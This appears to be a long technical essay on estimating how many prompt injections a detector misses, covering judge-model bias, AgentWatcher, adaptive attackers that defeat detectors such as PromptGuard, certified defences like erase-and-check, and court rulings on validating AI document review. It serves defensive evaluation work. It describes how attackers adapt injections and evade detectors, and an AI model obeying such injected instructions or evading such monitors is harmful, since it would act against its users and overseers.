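Suppose the detector catches 200 of 300 injections, and the judge recognizes 90% of injections in general but only 30% of those the detector missed. The judge finds 30 of the 100 misses, so after people remove the false alarms, recall appears to be 200 / 230, or 87%, instead of 67%. Correcting for the judge's general sensitivity barely helps, since 30 / 0.9 gives about 33 misses and a recall of 86%. If the judge is the same model as the detector and behaves identically, it finds no misses and recall appears to be 100%.

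Cormack and Grossman make the same point about document review. If the labels used as the truth contain random errors, no method can reproduce them, so even a perfect one scores below 100%. If the errors are systematic, a method with similar flaws can score well by repeating those errors. They therefore used one set of labels to guide their simulated reviews and another to score them.

To correct the count of misses, testers need the judge's sensitivity specifically to injections that the detector missed. They can estimate it by planting instructions and running the judge on the ones the detector misses. If the detector misses 50 planted instructions and the judge catches 15 of them, the judge's sensitivity is 30%, and dividing the 30 misses the judge found by 0.3 gives the correct total of 100. With only 50 planted instructions, however, the 95% interval for that sensitivity is 18% to 45%,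 so the detector's recall could be from about 54% to 75%. The estimate also assumes that real misses are as hard for the judge to recognize as planted ones.

A judge, like a second detector, is less likely to miss the same injections as the first detector if it sees different information, such as the rendered page or the agent's next action. People should still read some segments that both the detector and the judge marked as clean.

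### Tracing an action to a few passages

The agent's action can also help to shorten the reading. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, present a detector that looks for the passages behind an action and ignores the rest. It works like this:

1. When the agent chooses an action, a language model with 8 billion parameters processes the user's task, everything the agent has read, and the action. The software records how much attention the action's tokens give to each earlier token.
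2. The software finds the ten neighbouring tokens with the highest average attention and keeps them with the 150 tokens before and the 50 after. It repeats this until it has three separate passages.
3. A second model reads the passages, the task and the action, applies a list of written rules, and decides whether there is an injection. If so, it quotes the injection.

The software keeps the surrounding text because models often give the most attention to tokens such as full stops, which hold information from the words around them. A human reviewer could read the three passages, 630 tokens in total, in about two minutes, while an input of 100,000 tokens would take five hours.

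On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell only from 73% to 71%. Giving the second model the full text worked about as well on AgentDojo and somewhat worse on a few long-document tests, so the main benefit for a reviewer is having less to read. A check takes about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues suggest running it only before risky actions. They report attack success rather than recall.

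The written rules nearly define an injection as an unauthorised instruction. Any request for work beyond the user's task counts, even if the agent ignored it. For agents that use tools, the rules exempt instructions needed for the task and anything from a source that the user named. These rules can conflict, as in the quiz's sixth problem, which is extra work but comes from the file that the user attached. The exemption for named sources is also risky. If the user asks for an email from Alice and an attacker has taken over her account, the attacker's instructions would not count as an injection. An operator who uses such rules to count misses would probably want to remove that exemption.

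AgentWatcher's larger limitation is that it is likely to miss an injection that had no effect in that run. Such text usually gets little attention when the agent chooses its action, so it is unlikely to be in the three passages that the second model reads. The second model's rules require it to report injections even if they didn't mislead the agent, but it can't report one outside those passages. An injection that depends on a trigger may go unnoticed until the trigger appears.

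Counting only the misses that worked can distort recall if the operator compares them with all catches. Suppose 40% of both caught and missed injections would work on the agent, and AgentWatcher finds only the misses that worked. It would find 40 of the 100 misses in the example, and comparing them with all 200 catches would give a recall of 83%. Comparing them with the roughly 80 catches that would have worked gives 80 / 120, or the correct 67%. To find those 80, the operator needs the same isolated replay as for capture-recapture.

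## Attackers who adapt to the detector

The guarantees in the earlier sections all concern a fixed population. That works for a lawsuit, where the emails already exist and searching doesn't change them. But an attacker can find out which injections a detector misses and send more of those. Suppose there are 1,000 known ways to word an injection, and a detector catches 990 of them. A random sample will correctly show a recall of about 99%. If an attacker then discovers one of the other ten and uses nothing else, the detector will catch none of the attacks that follow. A larger sample would only have measured the 99% more precisely.

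### Average, worst-family and adaptive recall

A report on a detector could give any of these figures:

- Average recall is the share of a stated set of attacks that the detector catches.
- Worst-family recall is the lowest recall on any one family in that set, such as attacks of one type or from one source.
- Adaptive recall is the share of targets for which the detector catches everything an attacker tries. It means little without the number of attempts and what the attacker knows about the detector.

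A detector can have high average recall and still miss almost every attack in one family. For example, the harmlessly worded instructions that Biswas placed in ordinary documents scored close to zero on three detectors. If attacks like these made up 5% of a test set and a detector caught everything else, its average recall would be 95%, but its recall on the worst family would be close to zero.

The type of attack a detector misses most often may also depend on the format of the input. When Chen and colleagues gave detectors web pages as Markdown instead of HTML, recall fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for three types of attack, but by only 4 points for attacks that openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

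Testers can get a lower bound on recall for the worst family by calculating a 95% lower bound for each family and reporting the lowest. They don't have to correct for the number of families, because the reported bound can be too high only if the bound for the family with the lowest true recall is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time. The lowest measured recall is less useful without a bound. If a detector has 90% recall on each of 24 families and testers use 30 planted instructions per family, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 80% by chance alone.

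BrowseSafe++ has 24 types of attack. To show at least 90% recall on every type, testers could plant 100 independent injections of each and allow up to four misses per type. A detector with 99% recall on every type would pass all 24 tests about 92% of the time. This takes 2,400 planted injections, and real injections of some types are too rare to supply 100. The benchmark's test set has only two examples of one type, so a detector that catches both has a lower bound of only 22% on its recall for that type.

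### A hundred attempts

If a detector catches each attempt with probability R and the attempts are independent, it catches all of k attempts with probability R^k:

| Recall per attempt | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A detector with 99% recall has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 attempts. To have a 95% chance of catching all 100, it needs a recall of about 99.95%. Showing with 95% confidence that its recall is that high requires a test in which it catches all of about 5,800 independent planted instructions.

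Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks and always gives the same text the same score. If an attacker sends one text 100 times, the detector has a 99% chance of catching every attempt and a 1% chance of missing every one. If the attacker sends ten texts ten times each, the chance of catching every attempt is about 90%. The average number of misses is one in both cases, but repeating texts concentrates the misses in fewer campaigns.

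The coding test in Anthropic's system card, described earlier, shows this clustering. If the 200 attempts on each scenario had been independent, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in 98% of the scenarios. The actual figure was 45%, presumably because some scenarios were much harder than others.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts makes a miss more likely. Suppose recall is 99% on the first attempt and falls by one percentage point with each further attempt as the attacker improves the text. The detector then has about a 10% chance of catching all 20 attempts, compared with 82% if recall had stayed at 99%.

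Both effects appear in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They took 1,024 tasks from BrowseSafe++ and let an automated attacker revise each injection up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without their own detector screening the pages. The last column shows what independent attempts would have achieved, starting from the same success rate on the first attempt:

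| Attempts | Tasks attacked successfully, no detector | With the detector | With the detector, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% | 10% |
| 16 | not reported | 69.6% | 20% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% | 59% |

From the second attempt to the eighth, each attempt succeeded on about 12% of the remaining tasks, far above the 1.4% at the start. After the sixteenth attempt, the rate was just over 1%, probably because the remaining tasks were the hard ones. Testing one attempt per task would have badly underestimated the risk from eight attempts.

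The arithmetic also holds only if a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. If an operator blocks a sender after detecting one attempt, and the detector has 99% recall, that sender has only a 1% chance of getting anything through. But an attacker who can download the detector can practise on a private copy, and the operator will never see the failures.

### What adaptive tests have found

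In the same experiment, the detector blocked 94.5% of the original injections, but after the attacker revised them, attacks got past it and succeeded on 82.8% of the tasks. Its adaptive recall against this attacker was therefore at most about 17%, and may have been lower because the agent may have resisted some attacks that the detector missed. The detector raised the attacker's average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failure as 64 attempts. It also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

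Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found a similar gap across 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. For most of the defences, attack success was originally reported as close to zero, but it exceeded 90% for most of them when the attacks were adapted to each defence. Four of the 12 were detectors. An automated attacker that could see their scores succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's classifier, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Since a successful attack had to get past the detector, recall against these attacks was below 10% for the first three and at most 29% for PIGuard. In Liu's test with fixed attacks, PIGuard had caught nearly three quarters of the injections in AgentDojo at its default threshold.

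Nasr and colleagues report that, on a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time.

The largest public test of hidden instructions in 2026 was a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. The competition tested agents rather than detectors, so its success rate is not a miss rate. Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often would not have.

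The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded was much higher, from 35% for Opus to 100% for Gemini. For every model, the number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. (An earlier competition, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.)

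Dziemian and colleagues also turned 2,679 of the successful attacks into a fixed test and replayed them on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus, although participants had successfully attacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. A test set of attacks that fooled a weak detector could similarly make a stronger one look almost perfect.

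The successful attacks were far from independent. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Once someone shares a template like that, attackers with little skill can use it.

Studies differ in what they mean by an adaptive attacker, so their figures are hard to compare. The attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gets up to ten rounds and can read the defence's explanations. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, the attacker adapts to the model's behaviour but never sees the detector's scores. A detector that does well in the second test could still fail against an attacker who can see its scores. Even the test most generous to the attacker gives only an upper limit on recall against adaptive attacks, since a better attacker might succeed where the tested one failed.

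### A proof for bounded changes

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that covers every attack of a certain kind, including ones that nobody has thought of. An early example for language models is erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) present in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It deals with harmful requests that a user disguises by adding text, such as a string of nonsense at the end. It needs a filter that classifies a prompt as harmful or safe, and a maximum number of added tokens, d. For text added at the end, it works like this:

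1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker has added at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the versions is exactly the original prompt. Any original that the filter catches is therefore still caught after the addition, whatever the added tokens are. For prompts P from some population and any addition α of at most d tokens, the theorem is

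average detection rate on P + α ≥ the filter's average detection rate on P.

The filter built on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and a small trained classifier caught all 120 in its test set. These rates are also the certified recall on the same prompts with any permitted addition. Estimating recall on other harmful prompts still requires sampling. Catching 120 of 120 gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 97.5% on recall, and only for prompts from the same population.

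The proof also covers additions elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of versions to check then depends on the input's length, n. The last column is a rough count for an input of 100,000 tokens with up to 20 added tokens in each block, or 20 in total if they are scattered:

| Added text | Growth in checks | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 20 |
| One block anywhere | n × d | 2 million |
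| Two blocks anywhere | (n × d)² | 4 trillion |
| Scattered tokens | n^d | more than 10^81 |

Checking for scattered tokens is slow even in short prompts. With the small classifier, the average time per prompt rose from 0.3 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six. Each check can also raise a false alarm, and Kumar and colleagues found that the Llama 2 filter wrongly flagged more safe prompts when the procedure had to check more versions.

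This theorem does not fit a hidden instruction in a long document well, because even if the filter recognizes the instruction on its own, the "added text" is the whole document around it. To recover the bare instruction, the procedure would have to check every short passage separately. For passages of up to 50 tokens in a 100,000-token input, that is about 5 million checks. To keep false alarms to 1% of inputs without assuming independence, the filter could flag no more than one harmless passage in 500 million, by the limit given earlier for segments. The proof also does not cover an attacker who rewords the instruction so that the filter misses even the bare version.

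Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check on 100 fluently written jailbreaks that fall outside the proof's conditions because the harmful request runs through the whole prompt, leaving no separate block to erase. Across six models, attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defence and 13.2% with erase-and-check. The result was the same whether the procedure erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

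### Newer guarantees

Other proofs assume that an attacker controls only a limited part of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) splits a long file into chunks, classifies each one and takes a vote. Changing one chunk can switch at most one vote, which narrows the gap between the two vote counts by two. If the gap is more than twice the number of chunks an attacker can change, the verdict cannot change. This works for a malicious file that an attacker disguises with small changes, but it would not find one injected paragraph in a harmless document, because the harmless chunks would outvote it.

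*SMSR* (2026) uses a related argument to protect an agent's stored memories. Its bound depends on how many of the entries the agent might retrieve the attacker controls. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, 2025) protects answers based on web searches by looking for a group of documents that don't contradict one another, favoring those from more reliable sources. It can keep an injected document from changing the answer, but it doesn't certify that a detector will find that document.

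SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks by making random changes to several copies of a prompt and taking a vote on the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a guarantee for this defence, which assumes that a jailbreak still works after a given number of characters are changed with probability at most ε. Operators have to estimate ε from a validation set, so a new kind of jailbreak could make the estimate wrong.

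Choosing a detector because it has a certificate can also mean choosing the weaker one. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a change to the training method raised the share of certified results from 41% to 68% with almost no effect on accuracy. In the same study, a linear probe with no certificate separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly on all three benchmarks.

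The most useful guarantee for an agent may be one that needs no detector. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that an agent can be secure if, as soon as it reads untrusted text, the software permanently removes the tools an injection could misuse. The proof covers every way the model might respond to a certain class of injections, so a detector's miss rate doesn't matter for that class. It doesn't cover models that use a secret to decide when to obey, or tools whose replies depend on how the agent calls them. The agent also can't use the removed tools for the rest of the task, which would rule out many jobs people want agents to do.

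### What sampling is still good for

None of these proofs gives an operator a miss rate for reworded injections in long documents. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that perfect guardrails are impossible in a certain mathematical sense, but notes that this does not establish how often a particular guardrail fails in practice. Measured error rates can therefore still matter a great deal when deciding whether to use one. The paper also warns that a detector's past successes are not enough to show that it covers unanticipated cases.

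A sampled estimate can rule out a bad detector. If a detector catches only 60% of well-known injections, attackers can often get past it without adapting, and those who adapt will succeed at least as often. Many attackers probably don't adapt to any particular detector. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came mostly from a few dozen templates, and an attacker who plants an injection on a web page for any agent that visits usually gets little feedback. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

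Fixed tests are also good at showing when a detector has become worse. Suppose an old version catches 190 of 200 planted instructions and a new version catches 180 of the same 200, missing 12 that the old one caught and catching 2 that it missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. The same totals would be weaker evidence if each version were tested on a separate set of 200, because a gap at least this large would then happen by chance about 6% of the time.

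### When an estimate expires

An estimate applies to one detector, one threshold, one kind of traffic and one set of attacks. When any of these changes, the old figure should lapse until testers have checked it again:

| Change | Why the old figure may be wrong | What testers need to do |
|---|---|---|
| New detector version | Scores can change even on old attacks | Rerun the plants, using new ones if developers trained on the old ones |
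| New threshold | Recall and false alarms both change | Recalculate from stored scores if nobody used them to choose the threshold |
| New traffic | Length, source and format affect scores | Measure false alarms on the new material and plant instructions in it |
| New attack family | The old plants don't include it | Add the family and give its recall separately |

Some of these changes are easy to overlook, such as an engineer switching an agent from HTML to Markdown to save money.

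A change in the mix of known attack families can also make an estimate wrong. Suppose a detector catches 70% of attacks that try to change the model's role and 95% of the rest. As the share of role-changing attacks in BrowseSafe++ rose from 21% to 35%, the unchanged detector's average recall would have fallen from about 90% to 86%. A confidence sequence would not solve this problem, because it allows testers to check the estimate repeatedly only if the population of attacks stays the same.

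Attackers don't announce new families of attack, so an estimate also needs an expiry date. Chen and colleagues found new combinations of attack features in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter. Three months therefore seems a reasonable limit, though an operator should retest at once if someone publishes an attack that beats its detector. Many estimates will expire sooner, because each retrained version of a detector needs a new estimate, and detectors need regular retraining to keep up with new attacks, according to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025).

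## Court disputes over whether a review was adequate

Once testers have estimated a miss rate, someone has to decide whether it is acceptable and who may check it. American courts have ruled on similar questions since 2012, because parties who receive documents in a lawsuit often suspect that the other side's search missed some. In the cases below, no judge treated a recall figure as decisive. The outcomes depended mostly on what the parties had agreed beforehand and what errors the complaining party could show.

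### A reasonable search, not a perfect one

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer who hands over documents to certify that the disclosure is complete and correct, as far as the lawyer knows after a "reasonable inquiry". Rule 26(b)(1) limits the search to what is proportionate. Judges weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents matter to the outcome, and whether the burden of the search outweighs its benefit.

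Neither rule sets a recall target. Twigger notes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that courts and lawyers have generally treated recall of 70% to 80% as defensible. This range is only customary, and a court can accept less.

### Objections to the method and to the results

According to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Judge Approves Predictive Coding Technology for eDiscovery*, the plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* accepted in principle that the defendant could use software to select documents, but objected to how it planned to do so. They complained, as described earlier, that a sample of 2,399 discarded documents was too small to estimate recall. In *Plaintiff Objections*, filed in 2012, they also argued that the judge should have required formal evidence that the method was reliable. Because the dispute was about a planned review, there was no recall figure to contest.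 Peck's 2012 opinion in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* approved computer-assisted review "for use in appropriate cases". District judge Andrew Carter rejected the plaintiffs' objections in April 2012, as K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports.

*Dynamo Holdings v. Commissioner* concerned the results of a review. The US tax authority, the IRS, wanted records of transfers between two related businesses. In 2014 the court let the businesses use predictive coding, an early name for TAR (U.S. Tax Court, 2016), and the two sides developed the process together. The IRS was unhappy with what it received, and in June 2016 it asked the court to order the businesses to hand over the remaining documents that contained certain search terms. The dispute was over 765 documents that the software had excluded as irrelevant, according to Mondaq's *Tax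 Court Finds Predictive Coding Satisfies Reasonable Inquiry Standard*. The businesses replied that these documents were from the wrong period or irrelevant for other reasons.

The court assumed the IRS was right that recall was too low, but still refused the request. K&L Gates' *Use of Predictive Coding was "Reasonable Inquiry"* (2016) explains that the judge thought the IRS was relying on two myths: that people reading every document would have done a near-perfect job, and that the law entitles anyone to a perfect response. Mondaq's *US Tax Court Gives Strong Boost to Computer Assisted Review* points out that the IRS had criticized only the results, not the method.

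The decision is probably legally correct, since the IRS had helped to design the process. But a reasonable process can still work badly, and *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* (2016) describes the case as one of high cooperation and poor results.

### Ordering a test in advance

Courts have been more willing to require sampling when the parties are still planning the search. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, a case about the price of the drug Acthar, the parties had agreed to search by keyword but disagreed about what to do afterwards. The plaintiffs wanted Mallinckrodt to read a random sample of the documents that contained none of the keywords, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. Mallinckrodt offered only to discuss more keywords if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that some category of documents was missing.

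In *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sided with the plaintiffs. Nobody had run the search yet, so the plaintiffs could not point to a gap in its results, and he did not require them to. He reasoned that any search misses some relevant documents and that a party finds out how many by sampling. He therefore considered sampling part of a reasonable inquiry, whether software or keywords had selected the documents.

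The company also argued that the sample would be expensive, but gave no evidence. At one minute per document, reviewing about 2,400 documents would take 40 hours, which is little for a case that Johnston said could decide the company's future. He set no maximum for elusion. The company had to hand over any relevant documents in the sample, and the parties would then discuss whether to search further. If they disagreed, he would weigh costs and benefits again and might consider making the plaintiffs pay for some of the extra work.

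A 2024 order in a group of lawsuits by passengers who accused Uber of failing to protect them from sexual assault went further by letting the plaintiffs check the sample. Uber wanted to decide for itself whether its validation results were good enough. The plaintiffs wanted to read the validation sample without knowing how Uber had classified each document, and to discuss remedies if estimated recall was below 80%. Uber objected that this gave them too much say in its search and that hardly any review could be expected to reach 80%.

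In *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted the blind check but excluded privileged documents. The two sides had to log every document they disagreed about, try to settle the disagreements and bring any they couldn't settle to the court. Uber also had to disclose the counts behind its recall estimate. The court kept 80% recall as a trigger for discussion but said that a review with less than 70% recall could be adequate and one with 70% to 80% could be inadequate, depending on how many documents the review had missed and what they contained.

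The order also called for validation procedures covering end-to-end recall, which counts the losses at every stage, including keyword filters and human review. It let Uber filter by keyword before using the software, and it did not require Uber to agree on a training set with the plaintiffs, because Uber's software did not need one.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In the summer of 2026, judges in one California district dealt with three disputes or agreements about document review by software in about a week. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accused LinkedIn of monopolizing professional social networking. LinkedIn planned to filter the files of 19 people with 25 search strings. It would then use Relativity aiR, a review tool built on a large language model, to identify which of the remaining 204,444 documents were responsive, meaning they matched the other side's requests. The tool had no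 training examples from the case, and people would check only samples of its results.

The plaintiffs asked for an end to the keyword filter and a review of all 19 people's complete files. They also asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the tool. They did not challenge the use of a language model to make the final decisions. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls the ruling the first in a federal court to accept such use.

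Magistrate judge Laurel Beeler denied all of the plaintiffs' requests in an order signed on June 30. She found that they had not shown that any of the filter's search strings was too narrow. Two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so reviewing everything would have been a substantial burden, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied*. She told the parties to discuss the strings and said the plaintiffs could return with specific objections.

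Beeler refused the information for two reasons. First, the parties' existing agreement only required a party to disclose that it intended to use TAR, and she counted a language model as a form of TAR. Second, the request was "discovery on discovery", an investigation of how the other side searched rather than of the facts of the case. Courts disfavour this unless the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review, which Beeler considered insufficient. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) write in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that neither the size of the review nor general unease will justify an audit.

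The court upheld LinkedIn's plan without seeing a recall or elusion figure. But in an earlier order, in *Updateme Inc. v. Axel Springer SE et al*, Beeler (2018) told the defendants to report how many documents they had reviewed in one disputed group and what share were responsive.

### FTC v. Uber

Two days after Beeler signed her order, magistrate judge Thomas Hixson ruled on a challenge by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was suing Uber. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said it was 25% finished. The FTC extrapolated a total of about 72,000, which it called shockingly low. Uber answered that its estimate had left out Slack messages and that the total would be closer to 156,000. Only 10% of the documents Uber reviewed were responsive. Uber said this was because its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that Uber's reviewers were defining "responsive" too narrowly.

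The FTC asked Hixson to raise the review's recall target from 75% to 85%. He refused because the production deadline was 11 days away, but he granted its request for a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive when they first trained the software. If the reviewers had taught the software too narrow a definition, he could order Uber to retrain it. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Hixson wrote of the 10% figure that there was "no real way to answer that question without data".

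Uber argued that the documents would reveal its lawyers' thinking, which the law protects as work product. Hixson replied that the same argument would apply to the responsive documents, so no one would ever have to produce anything.

A sample of 300 can be surprisingly informative here because responsive documents are common. Suppose the reviewers marked 100 of every 1,000 training documents as responsive, all correctly. The table shows how much they would have missed if the FTC's objections were right:

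| Wrongly rejected documents in the sample of 300 | Share of responsive documents the reviewers recognized | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% to 100% |
| 3 | 92% | 79% to 98% |
| 15 | 69% | 58% to 80% |
| 30 | 53% | 44% to 62% |

These figures measure only the reviewers' judgment on the training documents. The software could make further mistakes, and the keyword filter could have removed responsive documents earlier.

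The two rulings addressed different requests, so they do not directly conflict. The FTC had a concrete theory of what was wrong and asked for a small sample that could test it. The *Schulte* plaintiffs wanted performance figures for the whole review without a theory of what was missing. The FTC had not proved a deficiency either, but Hixson accepted that it needed data to do so.

### James v. Cerebras

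In *James v. Cerebras*, authors accuse a chip company of training language models on pirated books. In early July the court entered the parties' agreement on how each would search for documents. A party that uses AI to decide what to produce must disclose the model and its version, all prompts, and any change to a prompt within three business days. A party can withhold a proprietary prompt, but the other side's lawyers can inspect it under a confidentiality order.

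The party must also sample the documents the AI excluded, with 95% confidence and a margin of two points, and report recall, precision and elusion. If elusion exceeds 3%, the parties must discuss corrective steps. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists most of these terms. These terms cover much of what the *Schulte* plaintiffs failed to get.

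Twigger considers the 3% limit fairly aggressive, but how strict it is depends on how common relevant documents are. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant and the AI selects 1,200 of them and nothing else. The other 98,800 documents contain 2,800 relevant ones, so elusion is 2.8% and the review passes with a recall of 30%. The 3% limit does not catch this problem, but the recall figure that the parties must also report would reveal it. Injections are much rarer, so even a detector that flagged nothing would meet the 3% limit.

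Twigger says she would not have agreed to as much disclosure as the company did. She points out that its law firm also represents OpenAI in similar copyright cases, and guesses that the firm agreed because its lawyers had seen what it costs to fight over each AI question separately and preferred to resolve them all at once.

### The argument over disclosure

The *Schulte* rule is close to circular for the party requesting documents. That party needs a specific deficiency to see the numbers, but it often needs the numbers to find a deficiency. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that only the producing party has the data to measure elusion. It suggests comparing the documents with other sources and looking for missing people or broken email threads. These checks can reveal a missing document only if its absence leaves a trace.

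District judge John Bates sided with the requesting party on July 10 in a case about class action settlements. The defendants argued that Rule 26(g) does not require any particular validation, but Bates ordered a validation process and allowed technology-assisted review (TAR) only if the parties first agreed on a protocol. He wrote that without validation, "discovery would be a black box", according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026).

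Producing parties answer that they know their own files best and that every disclosure costs money. Holland & Knight (2026) complains that opponents and prosecutors sometimes act as if AI had removed the burden of discovery, although collecting and storing the data is still expensive. The firm argues that companies adopt AI to reduce the cost of discovery, and that an opponent should not be able to use this to justify a wider search. Prompts may also reveal a lawyer's strategy, and some courts have protected them as work product.

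Another fear is endless side disputes, since the parties can argue over each number. Sidley recounts that in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the parties disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion, and how precisely. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, which by the textbook formula requires a sample of about 3,400 documents. The defendants wanted 95% confidence with a margin of five points, which requires about 385.

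Cost is a strong argument against running a language model over terabytes of files, but a weak one against disclosing an elusion estimate. The estimate takes perhaps a week of reading, and a careful party would want it for its own certificate anyway. The worry about side disputes seems more serious, because a single elusion figure can lead to arguments about every document in the sample, and neither side has much reason to give way once it knows which answer helps it.

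Timing explains much of the pattern in these cases. Johnston, Bates and the court in the Uber passenger lawsuits required validation while the parties were still settling the rules. So did the judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, who thought it appropriate for the parties' protocol to "meaningfully address validation procedures", according to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* (2025). In *Schulte* and *Dynamo*, the complaining parties lost after asking for more than an existing arrangement gave them. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) notes that the *Schulte* parties negotiated their agreement in 2023, did not cover AI review in it and never tried to amend it.

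### Whether recall and precision are enough

Some critics think that even full disclosure of the usual figures would not settle whether a generative AI review is sound. At the Legalweek conference in March 2026, lawyers staged a mock hearing about Relativity aiR. Peck, a retired judge, played the judge and approved the review based on its validation statistics. Cameron objected in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* that recall and precision measure whether the production contained the right documents, but not whether the AI's summaries were faithful, whether its reasons for calling a document privileged were correct, or whether it steered lawyers away from an important witness.

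He also pointed out that the same prompt can give different results an hour later, and that nobody had tested these tools in an independent blind benchmark like the TREC Legal Track. He would let lawyers use generative AI for production decisions only after it has been shown to be at least as accurate and reliable as older software had to be.

The objection about summaries is fair, but it doesn't affect the narrower question of which documents a party should produce. If reviewers draw a random sample from the finished review and label it blind, the recall estimate is valid regardless of how the tool made its decisions. Variation between runs doesn't matter much either, because the sample comes from the one run used in the lawsuit.

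Variation between runs matters more for an injection detector, because a language-model judge screens new material every day and an attacker can resend the same text until the judge lets it through. Testers should therefore run each planted instruction several times and count the instructions that the judge misses at least once. Cameron's point about independent benchmarks also applies to detectors, whose vendors often choose their own tests.

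### What a vendor and its customer can borrow

The clearest lesson is to agree on the test before anyone sees the results, because it is easier to be fair when neither side knows which terms will help it. A customer who buys a detector without a testing clause is in roughly the same position as the *Schulte* plaintiffs, and the vendor may owe it nothing. The agreement should settle what counts as an injection, which traffic the test covers, who draws the sample and what happens if the result is poor.

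Unlike the *Schulte* plaintiffs, a customer can usually run the detector itself. It can plant instructions in its own traffic and count the misses without asking the vendor for anything. But it can't see the vendor's training data, so the vendor should disclose which public datasets it used. The customer can then avoid testing on them.

Another easy check, based on the sample in *FTC v. Uber*, is for a customer to ask to read 300 random training examples that the vendor labelled harmless. If some of them are polite requests to forward a mailbox, the vendor has been training the detector to ignore attacks that the customer cares about.

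Blind review from these court disputes can be used to evaluate a detector with almost no changes. The people who label a sample should not know which items the detector flagged, and the vendor and customer can each label the sample separately. They can log their disagreements, as in the Uber passenger lawsuits, and report recall under both sets of labels if any disagreements remain unresolved.

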